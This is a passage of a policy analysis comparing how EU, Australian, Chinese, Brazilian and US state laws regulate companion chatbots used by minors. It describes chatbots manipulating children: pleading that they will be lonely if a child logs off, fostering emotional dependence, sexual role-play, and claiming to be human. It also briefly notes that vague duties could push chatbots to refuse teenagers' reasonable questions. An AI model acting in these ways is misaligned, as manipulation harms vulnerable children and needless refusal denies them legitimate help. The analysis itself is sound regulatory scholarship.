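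ChatGPT's designation does not bring it under Article 28, because the article applies to online platforms and not to search engines. Article 28 bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. OpenAI announced this summer that it would open ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. It will have to include its ad system in its risk assessment and publish a record of the ads, but the Article 28 ban would not apply.

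Enforcement against built-in assistants has barely begun. The European Commission's list of actions, updated on 24 July 2026, includes formal proceedings opened against Snapchat on 26 March 2026 and three sets of preliminary findings against Meta since October 2025. It is unclear from the list whether any of these cases covers My AI or Meta's assistant, because it gives dates but not subjects. The only entry that names an AI assistant is the January 2026 investigation of Grok on X.

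Snap would also have a weak case if it argued that Articles 34 and 35 do not cover My AI on the grounds that children talk to it in the messaging part of the app. According to Agence Europe, the Commission said in October 2025 that AI models could come under the DSA when a company builds them into a service the Commission has already designated. The regulators' report also lists generative AI features in very large platforms as a risk factor for minors.

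The Commission can act on companion apps indirectly through app stores. Apple's and Google's stores are very large online platforms, so the Commission can require them to address the risks of distributing a companion app to children, even if the app's provider has no such duty. A store can enforce an age rating or remove an app, but it can't see what a character writes to a child, and many companion services also work in a browser.

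### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act applies whether or not users share or search for content, so it covers standalone companion apps of any size. Two of its provisions matter most for children.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age. The ban applies when the system's purpose or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that the company meant to manipulate anyone.

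The harm requirement is harder to meet. The character that tells a boy it will be lonely if he goes to bed plays on a child's readiness to believe in its feelings, and it changes what he does. One late night is probably not significant harm, but months of lost sleep and missed school might be. A regulator would then have to show that the chatbot's appeals were reasonably likely to cause that harm, using the same unsettled evidence that makes time limits hard to justify. The ban is more useful against a character that coaxes a child into self-harm, because that harm is clearly significant.

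Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A seven-year-old may not realise that a talking doll is an AI system even if an adult would, and the Act's preamble says providers should take account of age where a system is meant for children. Providers must give the information no later than the first interaction, so they could tell a child only once, whereas the guidelines on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act recommend a warning that stays available throughout. Disclosure is also a modest protection against emotional dependence, because a child can know that a character is software and still feel unable to stop talking to it.

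The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of the AI Act's duties but not the duty to tell users that they are interacting with a chatbot. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, lists the new dates for the bans, the marking rule and the Annex III duties in its summary, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

| Applies from | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age |
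| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and CSAM; duty to mark AI output, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as education and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

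Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI.

### Why a companion chatbot is not automatically "high-risk"

The AI Act reserves its most demanding duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. Those duties include considering whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. But "high-risk" is a legal category, and a companion app that could harm children does not necessarily fall within it.

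An AI system can be classed as high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III. The list includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In most of these settings, an institution makes decisions about people. Software that marks a pupil's exam is therefore high-risk, but a companion chatbot the pupil talks to is not, because Annex III does not list companionship.

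Some companion apps could still qualify as high-risk because of a particular feature. Annex III covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, so an app that detects sadness in a child's voice might be high-risk, while one that detects it in the child's typed words would not be, because such text is not biometric data. The child does not obviously need more protection in the first case.

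An AI system can also be classified as high-risk through product safety law, which covers toys. This happens if the system is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, narrows what counts as a safety component. The component's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and building AI into a product does not by itself give it that purpose. The model that makes a doll talk would probably fail this test, although a regulator might argue that the whole doll is the AI product.

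The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the areas already listed. Companionship would need a new area, so the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, would have to agree on an amendment.

### The Digital Fairness Act and the call for a minimum age

The Digital Fairness Act is a planned update of EU consumer law that the Commission scheduled to propose in the last quarter of 2026. It follows a Commission review of whether consumer law still protects people from manipulative and addictive design. Even if the Commission kept to that date, Parliament and the Council would have to negotiate the text, so the act is unlikely to bind any chatbot company before 2028.

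Consumer law suits companion apps better than the DSA does in one respect, because it applies to any business that deals with consumers, regardless of who wrote the content. A Digital Fairness Act would therefore probably cover AI companions. It may or may not include specific rules for them, such as rules on characters that plead with a child to stay, as Parliament and the Council have not yet adopted the text.

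Existing consumer law already restricts some of these practices. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans advertising that directly urges children to buy something, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that the directive applies in full to commercial practices aimed at minors. A chatbot character that tells a 12-year-old to buy a premium subscription to keep talking is very likely breaching the directive. The case is much weaker if the character begs the child to stay but doesn't promote a purchase.

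In a November 2025 resolution, the European Parliament called for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission could propose a law based on it. Such a law would have to define AI companions and settle whether ChatGPT is one. An age limit would also not regulate how a chatbot interacts with minors who are allowed to use it, including 13-year-olds with parental consent.

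### Existing law or a new instrument?

The European Board for Digital Services defends existing law, arguing that the DSA's risk framework allows "the flexible identification of features that may be harmful to minors" and so keeps up with new technology. The Board's members enforce the DSA and could be expected to favor it, but ChatGPT's designation supports their argument, because the DSA was drafted before ChatGPT existed and now applies to it without amendment.

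New laws also take years to apply. The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, and it did not apply in full until February 2024. Delays can continue after adoption. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. A companion chatbot law agreed in 2028 could face a similar delay.

The argument for a new instrument is that existing law does not adequately cover some services. A companion app with two million users in the EU, no web search and no published characters has no duty under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act because it is too small, and none under Article 28 because it is not an online platform. The AI Act requires it to disclose that it is a machine and forbids the most harmful manipulation. Neither law requires its maker to assess the risks to children in advance or to have a crisis protocol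 for a child who mentions suicide.

This gap is fairly narrow, and Parliament and the Council could close it without a new AI code by extending Article 28 to any chatbot that children can use. The Commission could then adapt its existing guidelines. The legislators would also have to drop the exemption for small companies, since a firm with 30 employees can run a companion app for millions of people. EU law already sets a precedent by requiring video-sharing platforms of every size to operate age verification for material that could impair children's development, and a small company that sells simulated relationships to teenagers has no better claim to an exemption.

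## Rules written for chatbots in Australia, China and Brazil

A companion app with no web search and no contact between users has few duties under the UK and EU laws on harmful content. Australia, China and Brazil all regulate such an app. In Australia, trade associations drafted detailed codes and a regulator made them binding. The Chinese government issued rules specifically for AI that simulates a human personality. Brazil passed a law on children and digital services that is broad enough to cover chatbots.

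### Australia: codes drafted by the industry

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, associations that represent technology, telecoms and games companies first draft the rules as industry codes. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can register these codes only if they provide "appropriate community safeguards", according to eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025). Otherwise she can write binding standards herself.

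The associations submitted their drafts in February and March 2025. In April the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told them that the drafts did too little about chatbots that simulate sexual encounters with children and left parents to switch on protections that should be on by default, eSafety reported. The associations sent revised versions in May, and in September she registered the six codes that cover chatbots, social media, app stores and similar services. The codes took effect in March 2026. A company that breaches a direction to comply faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

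Standalone companion apps come under eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025). Its AI rules apply to services that can generate any of five kinds of restricted material, which eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) defines:

- online pornography;
- descriptions of sexual activity "in a high impact manner";
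- encouragement of, or instructions for, suicide, self-injury or eating disorders;
- shocking or gratuitous images of violence that are real or look real;
- encouragement of, or instructions for, killing or seriously injuring someone.

The code counts text as material, so unlike the UK's age-check duty for pornography publishers, it covers an erotic app that sends only written messages.

For each kind of material, the provider must assess how likely Australians under 18 are to generate it on the service. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages before they can use the service or generate that material. If the risk is moderate, it can either check ages or prevent the model from producing the material, which includes testing the model regularly and fixing any problems found. If the risk is low, it does not have to do either. An app whose main purpose is to generate restricted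 material is automatically high-risk. Matching photo identification or estimating age from a face can be an acceptable check, but asking users to state their age is not.

This gives companies a sensible incentive, because a companion that reliably refuses explicit requests does not need to collect users' identity documents. But the company assesses its own risk, and a service is exempt from the AI rules if its controls make the risk "immaterial". If one reply in 100,000 contained restricted material, the company could call that risk immaterial, but Australian children reading ten million replies a month would still see 100 such replies.

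The codes also sometimes allow a company to take no steps on a measure that applies to it, but the company must be able to show that its choice was reasonable. Parliament can reject a standard that the Commissioner writes, but eSafety has acknowledged that codes drafted by industry do not go through parliamentary scrutiny. The quality of the rules therefore depends heavily on whether the Commissioner is willing to send back a weak draft, as Inman Grant did.

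### What four companion companies told the regulator

On 16 October 2025, before the codes took effect, eSafety sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. The notices required the companies to describe in detail how they had protected children between July and September 2025, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The questions concerned the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, which Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* describes as non-binding, so failing to meet them was not itself an offence.

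From the answers, published in March 2026, eSafety found that none of the four had robust age verification and that children could use adult features. Most of the chatbots did not warn users that seeking or creating child sexual abuse material could be a crime, according to MLex's *AI chatbots fail to protect children from online harm, Australian regulator says* (2026).

By then some of the companies had changed their services. Character.AI had introduced age checks in Australia and removed chat from its version for under-18s. Chub AI had withdrawn from the country. Nomi promised more age assurance, and Chai began to charge for chatting with its companions, though a subscription is a weak substitute for an age check because many teenagers have a bank card. The questions in the notices achieved quite a lot without a fine, but they may not explain all of these changes, because the codes were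 about to take effect and Character.AI was also facing lawsuits from American families.

Australia's regulator has shown that it will pursue foreign AI companies. In September 2025 it took action against a UK company over its "nudify" services under an earlier industry standard, according to AEI's *Australian regulator takes aim at chatbots*.

### The law that may replace the codes

The codes may soon be repealed. On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable risks before anyone is harmed. Providers must assess their risks in writing every year and strengthen protections for under-18s against pornography and content about suicide and eating disorders, according to *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026). The maximum penalty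 is 5% of global revenue. A September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would have repealed the industry codes when the new duty began, 12 months after the Act received Royal Assent. If the final Act kept that timetable, the codes will apply until about the end of 2027.

In October the lower house amended the bill to address a harm that the codes do not mention. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* describes an amendment by Kate Chaney, an independent MP, on chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence "in place of human relationships". It would not stop children from using chatbots. The Senate later amended the bill. If Chaney's clause survived, regulators will have to decide how to prove a breach, because companies can measure how long a child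 uses a chatbot but cannot easily tell whether the child has stopped seeing friends.

Opponents of the Act mostly object to its effect on speech. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). David Brat, the US ambassador, said "vaguely defined" harms would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The objection is stronger for social networks, which would be deleting what people wrote, than for a company changing how its own chatbot talks to children. But a vague duty could still lead a cautious company to make its chatbot refuse a teenager's reasonable questions about sex or suicide.

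### China: rules for human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other agencies published their final measures on human-like AI on 10 April 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* reports that the measures took effect on 15 July and include specific requirements on emotional dependency, minors and addiction. They apply to AI that simulates human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interactions with users. So the measures cover a companion app because of the relationship it offers, whether or not it searches the web.

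China bars providers from generating content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits, according to China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026). The ban goes well beyond Australia's list of restricted material. It could cover a character that threatens to disappear forever if a child logs off, even if no single sentence is sexual or violent. Compliance is also much harder to test, because the same farewell might amuse one child and deeply upset another.

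The regulator's draft of December 2025 would have required providers to get a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, according to GMT8 Press' *Cyberspace Administration* (2025). Providers would also have had to give guardians controls and offer a mode for minors, with regular reminders and limits on use. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a human staff member would have had to take over the conversation. Only the final measures bind providers, and they may differ from the draft on these points.

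Guardian consent lets parents refuse, but it is least useful to a child who turns to a chatbot because she cannot talk to her parents. Human takeover could save lives, but it is expensive. If an app has a million users a day and one in 10,000 mentions suicide explicitly, its staff must step in to 100 conversations a day, many of them at night. The software must also recognise these messages reliably, which is harder because teenagers often joke about dying.

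China's approach depends on state supervision, which made rulemaking fast. The measures took effect less than seven months after the draft, far less time than the EU's Digital Services Act took. The consultation lasted about a month and closed on 25 January 2026, so critics had little time to object.

The most obvious objection is privacy, because a company can detect dependence or distress only by analysing what children confide to its characters. The measures also aim to safeguard national security, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, helped issue them. Chinese teenagers therefore have good reason to wonder who else might read their conversations.

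### Brazil: a broad duty to children

Brazil's Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents (ECA Digital) took effect on 17 March 2026. Its first article covers every information technology product or service that is aimed at children and adolescents or that they are likely to use, wherever the company is based (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025*, 2025). The law can therefore cover a chatbot without anyone having to classify it as a search engine or a platform. Alana (2026), a Brazilian children's rights group, lists AI chatbots and internet-connected toys among the products covered.

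The disadvantage of such broad wording is that companies have to work out how it applies to chatbots. The statute requires digital platforms to prevent and mitigate risks to children, and has rules on parental supervision and age assurance, but it is much less clear what these duties require when a chatbot character tells a lonely boy that it loves him.

A decree implementing Brazil's ECA Digital treats AI systems that allow sexually explicit interactions as pornographic content, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Análise dos atos normativos de implementação do ECA Digital* (2026). Providers must hide or blur pornography by default until they have verified a user's age, and they cannot rely on the age a user declares. A chatbot provider cannot blur a reply in advance, so it will presumably have to block explicit conversation until the user passes an age check.

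Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation, sees a tension between the decree and Article 9 of the statute. The decree sets technical and organisational conditions for offering certain services, while a stricter reading of Article 9 would restrict those services further.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, enforces the statute and writes many of the detailed rules, so the law's effect depends heavily on the agency's judgement and resources. Decrees in 2026 reorganised the agency and strengthened its capacity to supervise companies, according to the law firm BMA. Its original job was to police the use of personal data, and deciding when a chatbot's expressions of affection become harmful to a child requires quite different expertise.

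### A 15-year-old starts a romantic role-play

Suppose a 15-year-old girl asks a companion chatbot to play her boyfriend. For the first month, the role-play includes declarations of love and an occasional kiss, and she stays up later and later to talk to it. Then she asks it for a sex scene.

Australia's codes do not restrict the first month, because nothing in it describes sexual activity in a high-impact way. The sex scene would probably count as high-impact. If the company has rated that risk as high, it must check her age before she can generate the scene, but it can leave the romance open to everyone. If it has rated the risk as moderate, it can skip the age check as long as it prevents explicit replies.

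The Brazilian decree also requires the company to withhold the sex scene from anyone whose age it has not verified. The UK government plans to go further and keep under-18s off chatbots that primarily offer sexualised content. The first month is harder to judge under Brazilian law. The company has a general duty to reduce risks to her, which could well include her lost sleep, but the ANPD would have to spell out what this duty requires. If the character is part of a social network, she also needs an account linked to a parent's, because she is under 16.

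Chinese law applies from the first message, because she is a minor seeking an emotional relationship. Under the December draft, the company would have had to get her guardian's consent before the role-play began, and to offer reminders and time limits. Under the final measures, it must avoid replies that could provoke an extreme emotional response or encourage harmful habits, such as staying up all night. A cautious company would probably not offer romantic role-play to minors.

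The main danger in the first month is dependence, and the Chinese rules give the company the clearest duties to address it. Chaney's amendment would address the same danger in Australia without making the girl ask her parents for permission. That is better for a teenager who has nobody at home to confide in, provided the regulator can find a workable way to measure dependence.

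## US state laws on companion chatbots

State legislatures have written the US rules on companion chatbots, while Congress has done little to regulate AI. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and became the model for later laws. Gluck (2026) calls it the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit. Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in March 2026. California has since rewritten the parts of SB 243 that protect children, and New York has passed a stricter law.

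### California's SB 243

The statute, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is capable of meeting a user's social needs. It must also be able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition turns on what the system can do, so a company can't escape it by advertising the chatbot for homework. The law excludes:

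- bots that people use only for customer service, business operations, research, technical help or similar work;
- video game characters that keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex;
- smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

Some duties apply to users of all ages. A company must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The company cannot let the chatbot talk to anyone without maintaining a crisis protocol and publishing its details. The protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line.

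The crisis protocol required by SB 243 can be minimal. If a boy tells a flirtatious character that he would rather not wake up tomorrow, the company must show him a hotline number, but the law does not require the character to stop flirting. It also does not specify what should happen if he repeats the message. Oregon's law requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot should intervene when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts, though Gluck notes that the law does not define the intervention.

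SB 243 adds three duties towards users the company knows are minors. The company must tell them that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. Written sexual role-play is mostly outside this limit, because a character can describe a sex scene without telling the child to do anything.

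From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The law also gives injured people a private right of action, which lets them sue without waiting for the state. They can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

Technology companies and child safety groups both opposed the bill. TechNet, an industry lobbying group, said it would stifle innovation, while Common Sense Media objected to its "industry-friendly exemptions", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger" (*The Answer Detroit's California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*). SiliconANGLE also reported that the law requires age verification, but the statute does not.

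Steyer had wanted a different bill, AB 1064, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. DLA Piper (2025) reports that Newsom thought this so broad that it might amount to a ban on children using chatbots, and that he promised to work on another bill in 2026. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign." Newsom's objection was still reasonable, because almost any chatbot is foreseeably capable of a harmful reply, and a careful company could have complied only by shutting children out.

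### How Oregon, Washington and New York differ

The laws in Oregon, Washington and New York all take effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares them with the version of SB 243 that applies until then.

| | California (SB 243) | Oregon (SB 1546) | Washington (HB 2225) | New York (2026 law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Human-like systems capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Systems designed to simulate a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Human-like systems able to sustain a relationship | Generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in natural language |
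| What triggers the duties towards minors | The company knows the user is a minor | The company knows, or has reason to believe, the user is a minor | The company knows the user is a minor, or directs the chatbot to minors | Restrictions apply until an age check shows the user is not a minor |
| Reminders for minors | Every three hours | Every three hours | At the start, then every hour | None in this law |
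| Limits on engagement techniques | None | Bans variable rewards, and guilt or loneliness when a user tries to leave | Bans eight techniques, including excessive praise and romantic bonding | Bans flattery, emotional appeals and simulated relationships |
| Who can sue | Injured people, for at least $1,000 per violation | Injured people, for at least $1,000 per violation | Injured people, under the Consumer Protection Act, with no fixed minimum | The attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation |

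New York also has an earlier law, in force since 5 November 2025, that requires crisis protocols and regular disclosure, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The new law leaves it in place. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) gives the earlier law's reminder interval as three hours.

Oregon and Washington require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating loneliness or distress when a minor wants to end a conversation or delete an account, such as by telling a child it will be lonely if he goes to bed. A regulator can test this rule by opening an account as a 14-year-old and repeatedly saying goodnight. Washington's ban on excessive praise is harder to test because someone has to decide how much praise is excessive.

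Washington also requires companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be human, even when the user asks. The crisis protocol it requires covers eating disorders, which California's does not mention. Under Washington's law, companies must take reasonable measures to prevent replies that encourage self-harm or describe how to do it, so they would have to consider a starvation plan that the UK's Online Safety Act might not cover.

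### A five-hour session

If a 15-year-old girl talks to a companion chatbot from 7 p.m. to midnight and the company knows her age, SB 243 and Oregon's law require the company to give her one reminder in those five hours, by 10 p.m., that the chatbot is not human and that she should take a break.

Washington requires companion chatbots to tell a child that they are not human at the start of a session and every hour after that. These notices do not have to suggest a break. New York's 2025 law requires a reminder every three hours, according to MultiState.

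SB 243 requires reminders for children during "continuing" interactions, but Gluck points out that it does not establish how long a pause must last to restart the count toward the next reminder. If five minutes were enough, a company might never have to remind a child who keeps putting her phone down.

If the company sent no reminders and 2,000 minors each proved one violation, it would owe them $2 million under California's or Oregon's law, at $1,000 per violation, before legal fees. If each minor had 30 such evenings and a court counted every missed reminder separately, the total would be $60 million.

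Families would receive those sums only if they won, which would be difficult. Each child must prove that the violation injured them, and it is hard to show that a missing reminder harmed anyone. In California, the child must also prove that the company knew they were a minor, which gives companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages. Oregon's test is easier to meet because it is enough that the company had reason to believe the user was a minor. A user's mention of their eighth-grade teacher may provide that reason.

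Washington sets no minimum award. Under its Consumer Protection Act, a court can raise damages to as much as three times the actual loss, up to $25,000, and add legal fees. Even tripled damages would be small for a missed notice that caused very little loss, so few families would probably sue over one. New York's new law requires no reminders. Violating its other rules 2,000 times could bring civil penalties of up to $50 million, but families could not sue under it.

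### Adam's Law: California's second attempt

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT. The Senate gave the bill final approval in a 39–0 vote, and OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

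SB 243 relies mainly on notices, while Adam's Law regulates how companies design and test their chatbots. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take measures that reasonably reduce them. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from engaging in 14 kinds of behaviour towards a child, such as expressing romantic interest, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, or claiming to be conscious. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text of Adam's Law.

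By default, the company must switch off push notifications and most memory of past conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, through a linked account. Under the default limits, the girl in the five-hour example would have to stop at eight o'clock. She could return later for a second hour, and nothing would prevent her from then opening another company's app.

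If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent with a linked account, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or both. It can notify the parent only if this does not put the child at risk of serious harm. At this stage the statute lets companies choose the crisis line instead of alerting parents, although Lecher reports that they will have to alert parents. Allowing this choice is sensible. Some children are suicidal because of what happens at home, and a company that knows only what the child typed cannot easily judge whether telling a parent is safe.

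Successive summaries published by CalMatters (2026) show that legislators weakened the bill by removing a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors and the right of families to seek punitive damages. The California Chamber of Commerce had led an industry coalition that opposed the bill "unless amended", although it called the bill an important step in the right direction (California Chamber of Commerce, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded complaints about a companion bill, AB 2023, from a startup group that objected to the cost and from the Children's Advocacy Institute, which thought the bill did too little for children.

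Families can sue under Adam's Law only for actual harm, with no minimum award of $1,000. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company committed one violation affecting 2,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $10 million if it was negligent or $30 million if it was intentional. The law therefore shifts much of the financial threat from private lawsuits to prosecutors, who have limited staff and many other cases.

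Independent auditors must check companies' compliance by 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Most companies that make specialist companion apps probably earn much less than that. The exemption spares them an expensive audit, but auditors will mainly examine the largest firms, whose products are not necessarily the riskiest for lonely teenagers.

Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a date, so under California's usual rule those duties end on 1 January 2027, but the new safeguards for children do not begin until 1 July. In between, Californian law on companion chatbots would still require a crisis protocol, but not a three-hour reminder or any specific limit on sexual images for minors. This looks like a drafting mistake, since nobody appears to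 have argued for a pause.

### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's new law on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to minors. Several concern obvious dangers, such as promoting suicide or encouraging a child to keep conversations secret. Others ban ordinary features of conversation:

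- suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human or alive;
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- giving replies framed as the chatbot's own opinions;
- flattering the user;
- using personal or health information from a previous session, or from more than twelve hours earlier.

A company must treat every user as a possible minor until an approved age check shows otherwise. The attorney general can seek penalties, damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

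California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent most of the behaviour it lists, so a company that tests its chatbot carefully has a defence if the chatbot still produces one bad reply. New York prohibits features that generate a listed output "at any point" in an interaction. A court might decide that a single compliment is not a "feature". Otherwise, New York's law would have the same weakness as Baroness Kidron's proposed offence in the UK, because no company can guarantee that its model will never write something prohibited.

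The rule on memory could make children less safe. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he wants to die, and on Wednesday he asks how many painkillers are in a standard pack. The Wednesday question seems harmless without the Monday message, but New York's law appears to forbid the chatbot from using that message. Adam's Law avoids the problem by exempting information necessary to ensure the child's safety. New York's attorney general can write detailed rules under the law, and would do well to start with a similar exception.

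The ban on characters could also affect education. A language app in which a model plays a Parisian waiter might be unlawful for a 15-year-old, even though she knows the waiter is not real. Justine Gluck told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

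Supporters think the breadth is necessary. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) presents simulated companionship as a danger in itself, created by a chatbot's personality, emotional engagement and use of personal data. On that view, a ban on explicit content alone would miss most of the problem. The argument is convincing for a character that acts as a child's boyfriend, but much less so for the waiter.

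### Which chatbots count as companions

How a law defines a companion chatbot often matters more than the duties it imposes. California's definition probably covers a general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users and answers warmly when a child describes a quarrel, even if it never raises emotional subjects itself, because it is capable of meeting a child's social needs. Washington's definition probably covers it too. Gluck notes that such definitions may include AI tutors and assistants whose main purpose is not companionship.

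Oregon's law would probably not cover the same chatbot. It applies only to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustaining a personal dialogue. All three features are required, so a company could avoid every duty in the law, including the crisis protocol, by removing the unprompted questions. New York's 2025 law also refers to memory and unsolicited prompts, so it is slightly narrower than SB 243, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

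This is the wrong result for a child in crisis, who may confide in the chatbot she already uses for algebra. A hotline referral would help her there as much as on a companion app.

New York's new law is too broad. It covers generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, and exempts research and technical tools only if they cannot respond on other topics. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft covered homework tools, coding assistants and language-learning apps. The final bill replaced "advanced chatbot" with "covered AI companion", but its definition would still include many of these products.

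A law's coverage can also depend on how its exclusions are worded. California's SB 243 excludes a smart speaker only if it neither sustains a relationship nor tends to provoke emotional responses, so the law would cover a talking bear that remembers a child's secrets. Oregon excludes standalone voice assistants without that condition, so the bear's manufacturer could argue that the bear is exempt. California has since imposed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, DanvilleSanRamon reports.

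Companies therefore have good reason to lobby over definitions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), an NPR investigation published in September, reported that Google was pushing for loopholes in the laws it was helping to write, and that technology companies were seeking rules that would exempt some of their key products. Such an exemption could benefit a large company far more than a lighter penalty, because it removes the product from the law altogether. But not every request to narrow a definition is an attempt to evade regulation, as the complaint about homework tools in New York shows.

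### Do reminders and referrals work?

California's requirement that companion chatbots remind users they are talking to software had been in force for less than three months when Washington and Oregon adopted their own, so legislators there could have learned little from its results. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* found that every companion chatbot law it tracked required such reminders. The reminders are unlikely to do much for a child who already knows she is talking to software and wants to continue.

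Readers will not be able to tell from the reports that companies must publish whether crisis referrals work, because the reports count referrals and not what users did next. Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and 1,000 of them express real suicidal thoughts. If the software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will refer 900 people who need help and 9,990 who don't. The company would report nearly 11,000 referrals, but readers could not tell from that figure how many distressed users the software missed or whether anybody called the hotline.

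Adam's Law should produce somewhat better evidence. Auditors must describe how companies tested whether their safeguards work, and companies must publish a summary of each audit. But the first audits are not due until 2029, and the full reports will stay confidential.

Legislators can require referrals before those results are available. Showing a hotline number to a teenager who was joking does little harm, and a referral may occasionally save a life. The two-hour daily limit needs better evidence because it affects every child who uses a covered chatbot, including those studying for an exam. A child whose parents will not link an account cannot get the limit lifted.

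### The patchwork objection

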